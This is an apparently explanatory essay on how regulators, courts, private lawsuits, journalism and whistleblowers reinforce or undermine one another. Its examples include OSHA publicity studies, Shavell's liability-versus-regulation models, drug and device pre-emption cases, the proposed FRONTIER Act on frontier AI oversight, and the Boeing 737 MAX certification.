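Journalists can report conduct that alarms readers even when it breaks no rule, while courts and inspectors generally need a violation before they can act. For a week in 2012, Facebook altered the feeds of about 689,000 users to test whether moods spread from person to person. No agency stopped the experiment, and it was far from clear that any law forbade it. When Facebook's researchers published the results in 2014, the outcry led the company to tighten its internal review of research.

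Reporters can also scrutinize the regulator itself, which courts seldom do when an agency has failed to act. In March 2019, after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners had crashed, the Seattle Times reported that the Federal Aviation Administration had left much of the aircraft's safety assessment to Boeing, something an aviation agency has little reason to disclose.

The weakness of press scrutiny is that newspapers need readers, so they favour dramatic stories. A hazard that kills 150 people in one afternoon leads the news, while one that kills 500 people over a year, one at a time in different towns, may get only short local reports that nobody connects. The ICCT's findings about Volkswagen were public for more than a year before most drivers heard of them, perhaps because emissions figures make a poor headline. Secret dangers are even harder to cover, because reporters have no claim to check until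 someone comes forward with one.

Scrutiny can also raise a false alarm. British newspapers gave wide coverage to a 1998 paper that suggested a link between autism and the MMR vaccine, and some parents stopped vaccinating their children. It took the reporter Brian Deer years to expose the research as dishonest.

### One press release and 210 inspections

In May 2009 OSHA told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties above a threshold of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. The releases went to local newspapers and the trade press. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this threshold to measure the effect of publicity. Where the threshold was $40,000, a workplace fined $41,000 was much like one fined $39,000, but more likely to appear in the newspaper. OSHA had not announced the threshold, so employers were unlikely to have tried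 to keep their fines just below it.

Johnson looked at the neighbours of the fined workplaces, meaning others in the same sector within five kilometres, and counted the violations that inspectors found there over the next three years. OSHA's offices followed the rule loosely, so a fine above the threshold raised the chance of a press release by only about 24 percentage points. Neighbours of workplaces just above the threshold had 0.40 fewer violations per inspection than neighbours of those just below it. If the press releases caused the whole difference, the effect of one release is

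0.40 / 0.24 ≈ 1.7 fewer violations per inspection

This is a 73% fall from the 2.3 that the neighbours would otherwise have averaged. Earlier research had found that an OSHA inspection cuts later violations at the inspected workplace itself by 28% to 48%. Johnson calculates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to match the improvement from one press release. Johnson's 2017 draft gave a figure of at least 40, but it counted only neighbours within five kilometres. The effect was smaller further away but still present at 50 kilometres, and that wider area contains many more workplaces.

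There are good reasons to believe the effect is real. In the draft, Johnson tried false thresholds and found no change at any of them. Nearby workplaces in other sectors did not improve. Before 2009, when only two regions were using the $40,000 threshold, neighbours improved in those two regions and not elsewhere. The size of the effect is much less certain. The standard error in Johnson's appendix implies a range from about 0.4 to 2.9 fewer violations per inspection, and the top of that range is more than the neighbours had to begin with. The figure of 210 inspections is uncertain for the same reason. Johnson also found in the draft that neighbours had 47% fewer inspections triggered by serious accidents, but that result was only just statistically significant.

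In counties where more workplaces had unions, a press release led to about 1.8 fewer violations per inspection within ten kilometres. Where fewer had them, it made no difference. Johnson concludes that employers feared what their workers would do with the news. OSHA's former director told him that company lawyers had said their clients worried more about a press release than about a fine. The effect also seems to have been larger where the main newspaper served a small area and was therefore more likely to print the story.

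However, OSHA's inspectors had already found every violation in these press releases. Johnson's result shows how far publicity can spread a regulator's discovery, but it doesn't measure what reporters find for themselves. The effect also depends on OSHA continuing to inspect. In 2025 the agency carried out 20% fewer inspections and issued 42% fewer fines for severe violations, according to a group of senators cited in Insurance Journal's *Senators Sound Alarm After New Data Shows Fewer OSHA Inspections, Fines* (2026). OSHA was still publishing the names of violators in August 2026, but with fewer large fines it has fewer names to publish.

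### When a local newspaper closes

Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter (2021) measure the effect of the press more directly in *When the Local Newspaper Leaves Town*. They identified 33 American daily newspapers that closed between 2003 and 2015, and 1,357 facilities of listed companies in the counties those papers had served. They compared the change in federal violations at these facilities, from the three years before the newspaper closed to the three years after, with the change at facilities elsewhere.

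After a local newspaper closed, violations at nearby facilities rose by 1.1% and penalties by 15.2%. A town's decline could cause both the closure and the violations, so Heese and colleagues checked for this. The increase was concentrated in counties that had only one newspaper, and at facilities of large or much-covered companies, which had the most press attention to lose. They also examined closures that followed the arrival of Craigslist, which took classified advertising away from newspapers but had no obvious effect on factory safety otherwise. These closures had the same effect.

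The two percentages are hard to interpret because Heese and colleagues measured penalties as the logarithm of one plus the dollar total, and most facilities pay nothing in most years. On that scale, going from no penalty to $15,000, about the median penalty, is an increase of 9.6, so a small rise in the number of facilities with any penalty becomes a large percentage. If an extra 1.5 facilities in every 100 received one penalty of that size each year, that alone would produce both the 15.2% and the 1.1%. The average facility has only 0.16 violations a year, so this would mean roughly a tenth more violations. Heese and colleagues infer from the gap between the two percentages that violations also became more serious, but an increase in the number of violations could explain the gap by itself.

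The data also include only violations that a federal agency caught. If newspapers help agencies find violations, some of the extra misconduct after a newspaper closed went unrecorded, and the true effect is larger than the measured one.

Local newspapers are far from ideal watchdogs. Advertising brings in about 60% of their revenue, and earlier research that Heese and colleagues cite found that they slant coverage in favour of local companies that advertise. The result is therefore a little surprising, and suggests that even a timid newspaper has some effect on companies that want to avoid its coverage.

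### Why true stories stay unpublished

Employees often sign confidentiality agreements, which let a company sue them for revealing what they learned at work. Jeffrey Wigand, a former head of research at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, had signed one. In 1995 he gave an interview about the company's practices to the CBS programme *60 Minutes*. CBS held the interview back because its lawyers feared that Brown & Williamson could sue the network for inducing him to break his agreement, even if everything he said was true. CBS broadcast it in February 1996, after the Wall Street Journal had published testimony he had given in a lawsuit.

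Since 2016, American law has protected people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of the law. It does not protect people who take the secret to a reporter, and it does little for employees whose company is doing something dangerous but legal.

Libel law can stop a story without anyone going to court. Suppose a local newspaper thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that a company will sue over an article, and that defending the case would cost $200,000. Even if the newspaper is certain to win, the expected cost is $20,000, far more than the article will earn. American law makes it hard for public figures to win such cases, while English law has traditionally required the defendant to prove that the statement was true. In 2008 the British Chiropractic Association sued the science writer Simon Singh for an article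 criticising its claims about treating children, and it dropped the case only in 2010. Parliament tightened the requirements for suing in 2013.

Access is often the bigger obstacle. The West Virginia researchers could test Volkswagens because anyone can get hold of one, and three cars were enough. Outsiders cannot test a product that is still in a company's laboratory, such as an unreleased AI model.

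Public attention can fade before a problem is fixed. The ICCT estimates that in 2025, ten years after the diesel emissions scandal, 16 million diesel cars with suspicious emissions, from many manufacturers, were still on Europe's roads. It cites a study by the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air which estimates that suspiciously high diesel emissions caused 124,000 premature deaths between 2009 and 2024. That figure comes from modelling, and some of the emissions may not have come from illegal software.

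### Insiders who are not paid

An employee can get past most of these obstacles because they already know what is going on. Most people who speak up cannot expect a reward under the False Claims Act. They usually raise the problem at work first, and many stop there. Volkswagen admitted that some of its engineers objected to the cheating software in 2006 and that a supervisor told them to carry on and not get caught. The secret then lasted almost nine years, although many people at the company must have known.

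In August 2015 a Volkswagen employee told CARB, against instructions from superiors, that the cars behaved differently in tests. By then CARB had its own measurements and was asking direct questions, so speaking up was much more likely to achieve something, and staying silent meant lying to officials. Had engineers reported the company in 2006, they would have had only their own word and whatever documents they could take with them.

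They would also have been risking their careers. An engineer on $120,000 a year who expects to be out of work for two years if she goes public stands to lose $240,000. Even with a legal right to back pay, her expected loss is still $168,000 if she has only a 30% chance of winning her case. She would be taking that risk to protect strangers who will never know what she did.

Brown & Williamson sued Wigand, who by then was working as a schoolteacher, and dropped the suit only as part of the tobacco industry's 1997 settlement talks. Other insiders do win compensation. In February 2026, OSHA announced on its *News Releases* page that the government had ordered companies in Texas to pay more than $200,000 to workers they had fired for raising concerns about asbestos.

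How well the law protects insiders who speak up depends on its details. Under the 1970 workplace safety statute, an American worker whose employer retaliates has 30 days to complain to OSHA, and only the government can take the case to court. A 2002 statute on corporate fraud gives employees of listed companies 180 days and lets them go to court themselves if officials take too long. Both laws mainly compensate people after the employer has retaliated, and neither can restore their colleagues' trust.

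Retaliation also affects people who never complain. A General Motors employee who helped draft the 2005 bulletin to dealers about stalling cars told the company's investigators that he had been reluctant to press hard on safety because he believed GM had pushed out his predecessor for doing so.

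## How one mechanism strengthens or weakens another

Oversight mechanisms often strengthen or weaken one another. When an employee is too frightened to speak up, inspectors, lawyers and reporters all have less information. A lawsuit can uncover a file that an inspector needed, and an inspector's approval can persuade a judge to dismiss a lawsuit. The formulas for combining several safeguards leave out these effects.

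### Lawsuits and rules together

Economists have worked out the interaction between liability and regulation in the most detail. Shavell compared the two in 1984 and picked out four facts about an activity that should decide between them:

- Who understands the danger. Liability leaves decisions about care to the company, which suits activities that the company understands better than any official could. Officials can easily learn how a dairy should pasteurise milk, so a rule works well there.
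- Whether the company could pay for the harm. If it couldn't, liability deters too little and a rule has the advantage.
- Whether anyone would sue. Harm that victims can't trace, or that appears decades later, also favours a rule.
- What the system costs to run. Courts have work to do only after harm, whereas a regulator has to check the careful companies too. This favours liability.

Many dangerous activities pull both ways. A chemical company may understand its plant far better than an inspector does and still have too little money to pay for an explosion. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, works out what happens when firms have to meet a standard and also face lawsuits. Each firm chooses how much to spend on care, *x*, which lowers the chance of an accident, p(x). The harm that an accident would do, *h*, varies between firms. Each firm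 knows its own *h*, but the regulator knows only the spread across the industry, so it has to set one standard for everyone. Under liability, a firm minimises

x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)

where *q* is the chance that it has to answer for the harm in court and *y* is the value of its assets. Society would like it to minimise x + p(x) · h.

In an example industry, a firm that spends *x* on care has a 1/(1 + *x*) chance of an accident. An accident does harm of 25 at half the firms and 100 at the rest, and the regulator cannot tell the two groups apart. Every firm could pay for the harm in full, but a firm that causes an accident has to pay only 64% of the time. The ideal spending on care for a firm whose accidents do harm *h* is √*h* − 1, which is 4 for a low-harm firm and 9 for a high-harm one.

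| Arrangement | Care at low-harm firms | Care at high-harm firms | Average social cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 4 | 9 | 14.0 |
| Best single standard | 6.9 | 6.9 | 14.81 |
| Liability alone | 3 | 7 | 14.375 |
| Liability plus a minimum of 4 | 4 | 7 | 14.25 |

A regulator acting alone has to compromise on one standard for all firms. Its best standard is 6.9, the right level of care for the average harm of 62.5, so low-harm firms spend too much on care and high-harm firms too little. Lowering the standard to 4 would help the low-harm firms, but the high-harm firms would also drop to 4, and the average cost would rise to 16.5.

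Liability removes that problem. High-harm firms spend 7 because they fear being sued, even if the regulator lowers the standard to 4. The regulator can therefore set the standard that suits the low-harm firms, which would spend only 3 if left to the courts. This is why the best standard is lower when liability is also in use.

The improvement over liability alone is less than 1% in this example, and it depends on the courts working reasonably well. If injurers paid less than about 45% of the time, high-harm firms would take so little care that the regulator would do best to go back to 6.9, and liability would add nothing. If injurers always paid, liability alone would reach the ideal. Shavell's own example follows the same pattern. The best standard for a regulator acting alone is $86.12 of care. With liability added, the best standard falls to $70 if firms have $80,000 in assets and face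 a 90% chance of suit, but stays at $86.12 if they have $60,000 and face a 50% chance.

Shavell also considers a regulator that knows something the firms don't, such as how toxic a chemical is. If the danger is much greater than firms believe, the regulator should set a standard so high that lawsuits don't make firms any more careful. If it is much smaller, liability already makes firms careful enough, and the regulator should set no standard.

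Frontier AI developers know more about their models than officials do, which favours liability, but they could not pay for the damage from a catastrophe, which favours regulation. By Shavell's reasoning, this supports using both, as long as lawsuits still deter developers to some extent.

### Judges who disagree

In Shavell's model, firms take too little care because they may escape paying. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson's 1990 model covers firms that don't know how much care a court will demand. The high-harm firm, whose ideal care is 9, shows how much this uncertainty matters if we now assume that victims always sue and that the firm pays only if a judge finds it careless.

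If half the judges demand that the firm spend 8 on care and half demand 10, it spends 10, because spending only 8 would add 5.6 in expected damages. It ends up slightly too careful. If half the judges demand 2 and half demand 16, the average demand is still 9, but satisfying the strict judges is now too expensive. The firm spends about 6 and accepts an even chance of losing in court if there is an accident.

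A regulator's minimum of 9 would bring the second firm up to the ideal. It would not affect the first firm, which already exceeds it. A minimum above 10 would only increase the waste. Much of frontier AI is still in the second firm's position, because nobody can say in advance what a careful company should do.

### When two agencies do less than one

Landau's 1969 defence of duplication in government answered reformers who saw overlapping agencies as waste. It relies on the fact that if agencies fail independently, the chance that all of them fail together is the product of their individual chances of failure. Landau also pointed out that the United States has a great deal of duplication by design, including two chambers of Congress and separate federal and state courts.

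In Ting's 2003 model, a politician decides how many agencies to assign to a task, and the agencies have their own goals and choose how hard to work. Extra agencies help most when none of them shares the politician's goals. They help less if even one does, because the others can leave the work to it, and several agencies can then do worse than one. Ting also finds that a politician may not need a second agency if the first can lose the task.

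The loss can be large. Suppose a search finds a danger 80% of the time, and an agency values finding the danger at 10 and counts the effort of searching as 6 on the same scale. An agency working alone searches, because the expected value of 8 is more than the effort. Now suppose two such agencies have the same task and neither knows what the other is doing. If both always searched, neither search would be worth the effort, and if neither searched, each would want to start. They can settle into a pattern in which each searches about 31% of the time, and together they find the danger only 44% of the time. In this example, making one agency clearly responsible brings the rate back to 80%, but the second agency then contributes nothing.

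Extra people can also bring dangers of their own. After the attacks of September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards on American nuclear sites. Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) warns that this could make the sites less secure, in three ways:

- Hidden common-mode errors. One fault can defeat every guard, and a new guard can be that fault, because guards can unlock doors. If each guard has a one-in-1,000 chance of helping thieves, there is a 9.5% chance that at least one of 100 guards would, and an 18% chance with 200.
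- Shirking. Each guard leaves the watching to the others, much as Ting's agencies do.
- Overcompensation. People who feel better protected take bigger risks, which can use up the extra safety.

The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* is an example of overcompensation. Each joint in its booster rockets had two rubber seals. Hot gas had damaged the first seal on earlier flights, but some of the people responsible still treated the second as a backup. On a cold morning in January 1986, the seals in one joint failed, and all seven astronauts died.

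Bunn (2004), *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, is a comment on Sagan's article in the same journal. A site's managers have to answer the question in its title. None of Sagan's three problems shows that a site already has too many guards. If the first ten guards cut the chance of a successful outside attack from 20% to 5% and add a 2% risk of an inside job, they are worth having. If ten more cut it only from 5% to 4% and add another 2% risk, the site is safer without them.

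The same trade-off applies to outside auditors of frontier AI. The first team with full access to a company's files may find many problems, while each later team finds fewer new ones and adds more people who could leak or steal the files.

### Neighbours who sue

Private lawsuits can also change how hard officials work. In 2010 Christian Langpap and Jay Shimshack studied citizen suits under the Clean Water Act, the main US law on water pollution, and examined their effects on public monitoring and public sanctions separately. A suit can affect each differently.

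Suppose neighbours sue a sewage works for exceeding its pollution limits. The environmental agency might drop its own fine because a court will probably impose one, but inspect the plant more often because the suit has drawn its attention. Or it might send its inspectors elsewhere because the neighbours are watching, and use evidence from the suit to impose a bigger fine. In both cases, a single measure of enforcement that combined fines and inspections could stay the same. Fewer inspections aren't necessarily bad, because if the neighbours watch the plant closely, the inspectors may do more good at a plant that has no neighbours.

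These suits also depend on public monitoring. Plants have to regularly report what they discharge, and campaign groups build many of their cases from these reports. If officials stopped collecting them, there would probably be fewer suits.

### How the law ties courts to regulators

In the examples so far, the mechanisms influence each other through people's incentives. The law also connects them directly by specifying how courts should treat a regulator's decision.

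Safety rules help injured people most through a doctrine called negligence per se. If a company breaks a safety rule and the breach causes the kind of harm the rule exists to prevent, many American courts treat the breach as proof of carelessness. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), New York's highest court held that driving a buggy at night without the lights the law required was negligence in itself, unless the driver had an excuse. Under this doctrine, the injured person does not have to show what a careful company would have done, which is often the expensive part of a case.

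The rule has limits. In *Gorris v. Scott* (1874), an English court rejected a farmer's claim for sheep that washed overboard because the ship lacked pens. The law required pens, but its purpose was to stop disease from spreading, not to keep sheep from drowning. The link also does not help an injured person if the regulator never wrote a rule.

Obeying the rules, by contrast, usually gives a company no immunity. This fits Shavell's model, which treats the regulator's standard as a minimum. A jury can take compliance as evidence of care and still decide that the company should have done more. Some lawmakers have given compliance much more legal weight. A 1995 Michigan law protected drug makers from most product-liability suits if the FDA had approved the drug and its label, with an exception for makers that had withheld information from the agency. Michigan repealed the protection in 2023.

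Pre-emption goes furthest in weakening other mechanisms. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019) explains that under the US Constitution, federal law overrides conflicting state law, either because a statute says so or by implication. Since most injury claims rest on state law, pre-emption can block a lawsuit as well as override a state regulation. Two Supreme Court cases show how much the outcome depends on the details.

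*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that burst in Charles Riegel's artery during heart treatment. The FDA had approved the catheter after a full review, and a 1976 statute bars states from adding to federal requirements for medical devices. The court ruled 8–1 that a duty enforced through lawsuits counts as a state requirement, so the Riegels could not argue that Medtronic should have designed or labelled the approved catheter differently. Patients can still sue a manufacturer that breaks the FDA's own requirements.

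In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court let the musician Diana Levine keep a jury award of about $6.7 million against the drugmaker Wyeth, even though the FDA had approved the warning label on its anti-nausea drug, Phenergan. A clinic had injected her with the drug, which got into an artery, and she lost her arm below the elbow to gangrene. Congress had not expressly barred such suits over prescription drugs, and Wyeth could have strengthened the warning without waiting for FDA permission.

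Each decision has a sensible argument behind it. The *Riegel* majority pointed out that a jury sees the patient a device injured but not the patients it saved, so it may demand a change that costs lives overall. The *Wyeth* majority argued that the FDA has limited resources to monitor thousands of drugs, that manufacturers know more about their own products, and that lawsuits reveal hidden dangers. The dividing line came to look arbitrary in 2011, when the court decided that federal law blocks similar claims against makers of generic drugs because they have to copy the brand-name label. A patient's right to sue could therefore depend on which version the pharmacist handed over.

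### One mistake, two failures

A regulator's approval can weaken lawsuits as a check on the regulator's mistakes. Suppose a regulator wrongly approves 10 of every 100 dangerous products and lawsuits correct 8 of those mistakes, leaving 2 dangerous products on the market. If juries give the approval so much weight that lawsuits correct only 4 mistakes, 6 dangerous products remain. If approval blocks lawsuits altogether, all 10 remain, and courts no longer catch any danger the regulator misses.

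Pre-emption isn't always a mistake, because it also spares companies from lawsuits over products that the regulator rightly approved. Its value depends on how often the regulator errs, how well courts correct those errors, and how much harm wrong verdicts do. It works best when the regulator has looked closely at the danger in question, and worst when the regulator never considered that danger.

OxyContin is a poor case for letting FDA approval block lawsuits, because the FDA approved its label with little evidence about crushed tablets. If the limit that *Riegel* placed on state-law claims over approved medical devices had also covered drugs, Purdue could have used the approval to resist claims about the label, though probably not claims that its sales staff had misled doctors.

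### Pre-emption in the FRONTIER Act

Congress is now considering how federal and state oversight of frontier AI should fit together. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Large developers would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and pay for a yearly outside audit. The very largest would also have to hire a federally licensed private organisation, called an independent verification organisation, to assess their safety work at least every six months.

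In exchange, Section 9 would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside auditing and incident reporting. States could still apply general laws, regulate how businesses use AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases. Despite the word "new," the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office lists the existing frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets.

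The bill's supporters argue that it replaces those laws with something stronger. *What They're Saying*, a release from Lori Trahan's office, quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI calling it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", though he also wants changes. The sponsors also expect the bill to have several enforcers, because state attorneys general who opt in could receive the assessment reports and sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Trahan's office (2026) said of an earlier draft in June that one standard with many enforcers means the federal government "isn't a single point of failure".

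That helps if a federal official is slow or unwilling to act. It helps much less if the standard is wrong, because every enforcer would apply the same flawed standard. For example, the official in charge could raise the 10²⁶ threshold but not lower it. If better methods let a company train a dangerous model with less computing power than that, the federal duties would not apply. A state that noticed the gap would have trouble acting, because the ban on state obligations protects anyone who builds an AI model, including developers too small for the federal rules.

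The bill would also concentrate federal power. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, a stronger power than any state law grants. But no other federal official, including the President, could restrict a model on that ground except through the same procedure, so if the Secretary wrongly judged a model safe, there would be no second federal review.

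*FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), notes that the bill's limits on states would apply at once, while a market of licensed verifiers would take years to develop. The bill's text supports the complaint, since it gives developers a year to publish their safety plans and doesn't require the very largest to have a verifier until a year after the first one with room for clients is licensed. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which supports the bill, also asks Congress to keep state laws in place until the federal replacements are ready. ARI also objects that the limits never expire and that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. States could probably still protect whistleblowers, since that is not one of the three areas where the bill limits them.

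State legislators had objected to the June draft even though it limited its main freeze on state laws to three years. On 16 June more than 200 of them, split almost equally between the parties, asked Congress to remove the freeze, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). One signatory was Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whose own bill would have made developers publish safety plans, report incidents within 15 days and let whistleblowers sue, Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports. The bill died in the state senate after the White House wrote to oppose it. Section 9 would forbid the first two of those duties.

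### A floor instead of a ceiling

On 19 November Trahan released a summary that changes the clause to "floor preemption", but she had not released the full text by the end of the month. State laws that protect people more than the federal bill does would survive, and weaker ones would be overridden. In Shavell's terms, the federal standard would become a minimum that others can build on. This would protect against a federal standard that is too low, the error that Section 9 would have spread to the states.

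It would also leave companies with different rules in different states. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports an estimate by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, which depends on the trade group's own assumptions. Matt Schruers, who heads the group, makes a better argument from examples. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reports his telling a panel that some states require websites to check users' ages while restricting the personal data needed to do so. He also said that conflicting rules cost small businesses most, which is a strong point about state technology laws in general but a weak one about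 disclosure rules for companies that spend billions on AI.

Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, told the same panel that Congress should adopt the strongest protections that states have written. Courts could then settle any direct conflicts. Under a federal floor, it can be hard to decide which law protects people more. A state might require more frequent audits than the federal law but let companies keep the results secret, and a court could reasonably find the state law stronger or weaker. Until a court decided, a company might have to obey both.

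Federal pressure can weaken state law even without an act of Congress. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules implicitly override laws like Colorado's. The privacy group EPIC argues that neither the President nor the commission has that power. But Colorado had already replaced its AI law in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC says the replacement drops many important safety and testing requirements.

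### Certificates that block lawsuits

The FRONTIER Act would largely preserve ordinary injury suits against developers, since states could still apply general laws, but it would limit suits against verifiers. If a licensed verifier assessed a model and a catastrophe followed, victims could sue the verifier only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. They could not use discovery until the judge had ruled on any early motion to dismiss. The assessment reports that verifiers send to the government would also be exempt from public-records requests, although developers would have to publish a redacted copy.

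Without immunity, few firms might enter the market, because a firm of fifty auditors could never pay for a billion-dollar disaster and no insurer would be eager to cover it. The bill lets officials revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out to be unsafe. But losing a licence is a small penalty compared with the harm, and officials would have to admit that their own licensee had failed. Developers also choose their own verifiers, which gives verifiers a commercial reason to be agreeable. Fiefia said Utah lawmakers are trying to work out how to prevent these conflicts of interest.

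Other schemes would protect the developers themselves. In a 2025 paper on private governance of frontier AI, Dean Ball proposed that government-approved private bodies certify developers who volunteer, in return for protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. California's SB 813, in its original form, would have given certified developers a defence against suits for personal injury and property damage.

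Supporters have two good arguments. First, a company has little reason to let a certifier inspect its work voluntarily unless it gains something, and a certifier can find dangers that courts would hear about only after someone was hurt. Second, certification makes clear what is expected of the company, which removes the uncertainty in Kolstad and colleagues' model.

The danger is that companies will do no more than the certificate requires. In the example with two kinds of firm, liability plus a minimum of 4 gave an average cost of 14.25. If meeting the minimum also protected firms from lawsuits, high-harm firms would cut their care from 7 to 4, and the average cost would rise to 16.5, above the 14.375 of liability alone. Raising the standard to 6.9 would lower the cost only to 14.81.

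The result changes if lawsuits rarely succeed. Once injurers pay less than about 45% of the time, a shield makes the outcome no worse in this example, provided the certifier sets the standard at 6.9, because lawsuits were adding nothing. A developer therefore has the best case for a shield when victims could hardly ever trace the harm to its model. The case is much weaker where victims could trace the harm and the developer could pay for it, because a shield would then remove an effective threat and leave the certifier's judgment as the only safeguard.

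## Shared dependencies that make mechanisms fail together

Regulators, courts, private enforcers and reporters can all miss the same danger without influencing one another, because they all depend on the same thing. In the second water heater story, they depended on test results that stayed in the manufacturer's files. Six such dependencies are common, and most of them played a part in two disasters, the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX and the British Post Office's prosecution of the people who ran its branches.

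### Six shared causes

The most important dependency is on the company for information, and it is easy to overlook after others have repeated that information. A regulator's approval notice, a medical journal review and a newspaper feature may all give a drug's rate of drowsiness as 2%, and their writers may all have taken the figure from the same company trial.

A technology may also have very few experts. Suppose a country has a dozen engineers who understand ski lift brakes, and five of them wrote the national standard, which requires a check once a year. The regulator enforces that standard, a judge uses it to decide whether a lift operator was careful, and a reporter who wants an independent opinion calls one of the five. If the brakes need checking every month, the regulator, the judge and the reporter will all make the same mistake in good faith.

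Trusting another body's verdict saves a lot of work, and it usually does no harm because the verdict is usually right. But it removes protection. Let each of two bodies miss a share *m* of dangers when it does its own check, and let the second body copy the first one's verdict a share *c* of the time. Then

P(both miss) = m × (c + (1 − c) × m)

If two bodies each miss 10% of dangers in their own checks, and those checks are independent, both miss 1% of dangers. If the second body instead copies the first body's conclusion four times out of five, both miss 8.2%, which is only slightly better than the 10% one body would miss alone.

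Secrecy rules stop oversight mechanisms from pooling evidence. A regulator might hold six complaints about a pushchair, a lawyer might have a sealed test of its hinge, and a reporter might have a tip from an employee who has signed a confidentiality agreement. Any two of these might establish the defect, but the rules prevent the three from sharing what they have.

Political or economic pressure can reach every mechanism at once when many people depend on a company. If a chemical works employs a third of a town, the council that inspects it, the newspaper that sells it advertising and the local people who would serve on a jury all stand to lose if it closes. The same can happen nationally with a state-owned company or one that accounts for a large share of exports.

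Finally, some harm is too fast or too large for any remedy that comes afterwards. If contaminated baby milk reaches 50,000 homes in a week, a lawsuit that takes three years can compensate the families but comes too late to protect them. Extra courts, lawyers and rewards for informants would change little, because they mostly take effect after the harm is done.

| Shared cause | Regulators | Courts | Private enforcement | Public scrutiny |
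|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company is the only source of information | Rely on its tests and reports | Can demand its files, but only once a case begins | Insiders know; outsiders know too little to sue | Needs a leak, or a product that outsiders can test |
| Few experts, one standard | Enforce the standard | Treat the standard as the measure of care | Needs the same experts as witnesses | Quotes the same experts |
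| Trust in another body's verdict | Accept a foreign approval | Give weight to approvals and past convictions | Lawyers avoid products that officials have cleared | Reports official findings as settled |
| Secrecy rules | Cannot share trade secrets | Seal evidence | Settlements silence plaintiffs | Faces confidentiality and libel suits |
| Political or economic pressure | Strong, through budgets and appointments | Weaker on judges, strong on prosecutors | Weak, since lawyers profit by suing | Comes through owners and advertisers |
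| Harm too fast or too large | Can act beforehand | Can act beforehand only on a likely harm | Mostly too late | Helps only if somebody knows in time |

Oversight bodies can also fail together because one has enough information to act but waits for another to go first. Such a body needs a reason to act without waiting, whereas one that lacks information needs a new source. Telling these problems apart requires finding out what each body knew at the time and whether it had the power to act on it.

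### One sensor and one approval

In 2011 Boeing decided to fit larger engines to its 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The engines sat further forward than the old ones and tended to lift the nose in some manoeuvres, so Boeing added software called the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal tail. MCAS acted on readings from a single sensor. If that sensor failed, the software could repeatedly push the nose down while the pilots tried to pull it up.

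The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the 737 MAX in March 2017, but Boeing's own employees did much of the checking. A long-standing American programme lets a manufacturer's staff act on the FAA's behalf while the manufacturer pays their salaries. About 45 FAA officials oversaw roughly 1,500 of these employees at Boeing, and by November 2016 the agency had handed over 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans. In an internal survey that year, 39% of the Boeing staff who replied said they had felt undue pressure.

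Delegation was defensible because Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft far better than officials could, and accidents on scheduled American airlines had killed only one passenger in the nine years before the first MAX crash. It failed with MCAS because Boeing changed the software late and did not tell everyone who needed to know.

Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual high-speed turns and limited each tail movement to 0.6 degrees. In 2016 it extended the system to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The Seattle Times reported that the safety analysis Boeing gave the FAA still listed the old limit. Manufacturers and regulators had long assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds, and the analysis used the same assumption. Boeing also withheld the result of a 2012 simulator session, which a U.S. House committee later uncovered. In that session, a test pilot took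 more than ten seconds to respond to a faulty MCAS activation and judged the outcome catastrophic.

The FAA officials who judged whether the aircraft met airworthiness standards knew that MCAS now worked at low speeds, because Boeing had told them. But a separate FAA group decided what pilots had to learn. In a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived that group. The group let Boeing leave MCAS out of the manual, so most airline pilots first heard of the system after it had caused a fatal crash. Boeing had money at stake, because it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. In 2022 a jury acquitted the more senior of the two pilots of fraud.

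Other countries' approvals of the 737 MAX added little protection. International agreements make the country where a manufacturer is based responsible for certifying a new design, and other authorities usually review selected points and accept the rest. Europe's regulator approved the plane in the same month as the FAA. Sharing reviews this way avoids repeating thousands of tests, but it meant that dozens of approvals relied largely on one American review, which relied largely on Boeing.

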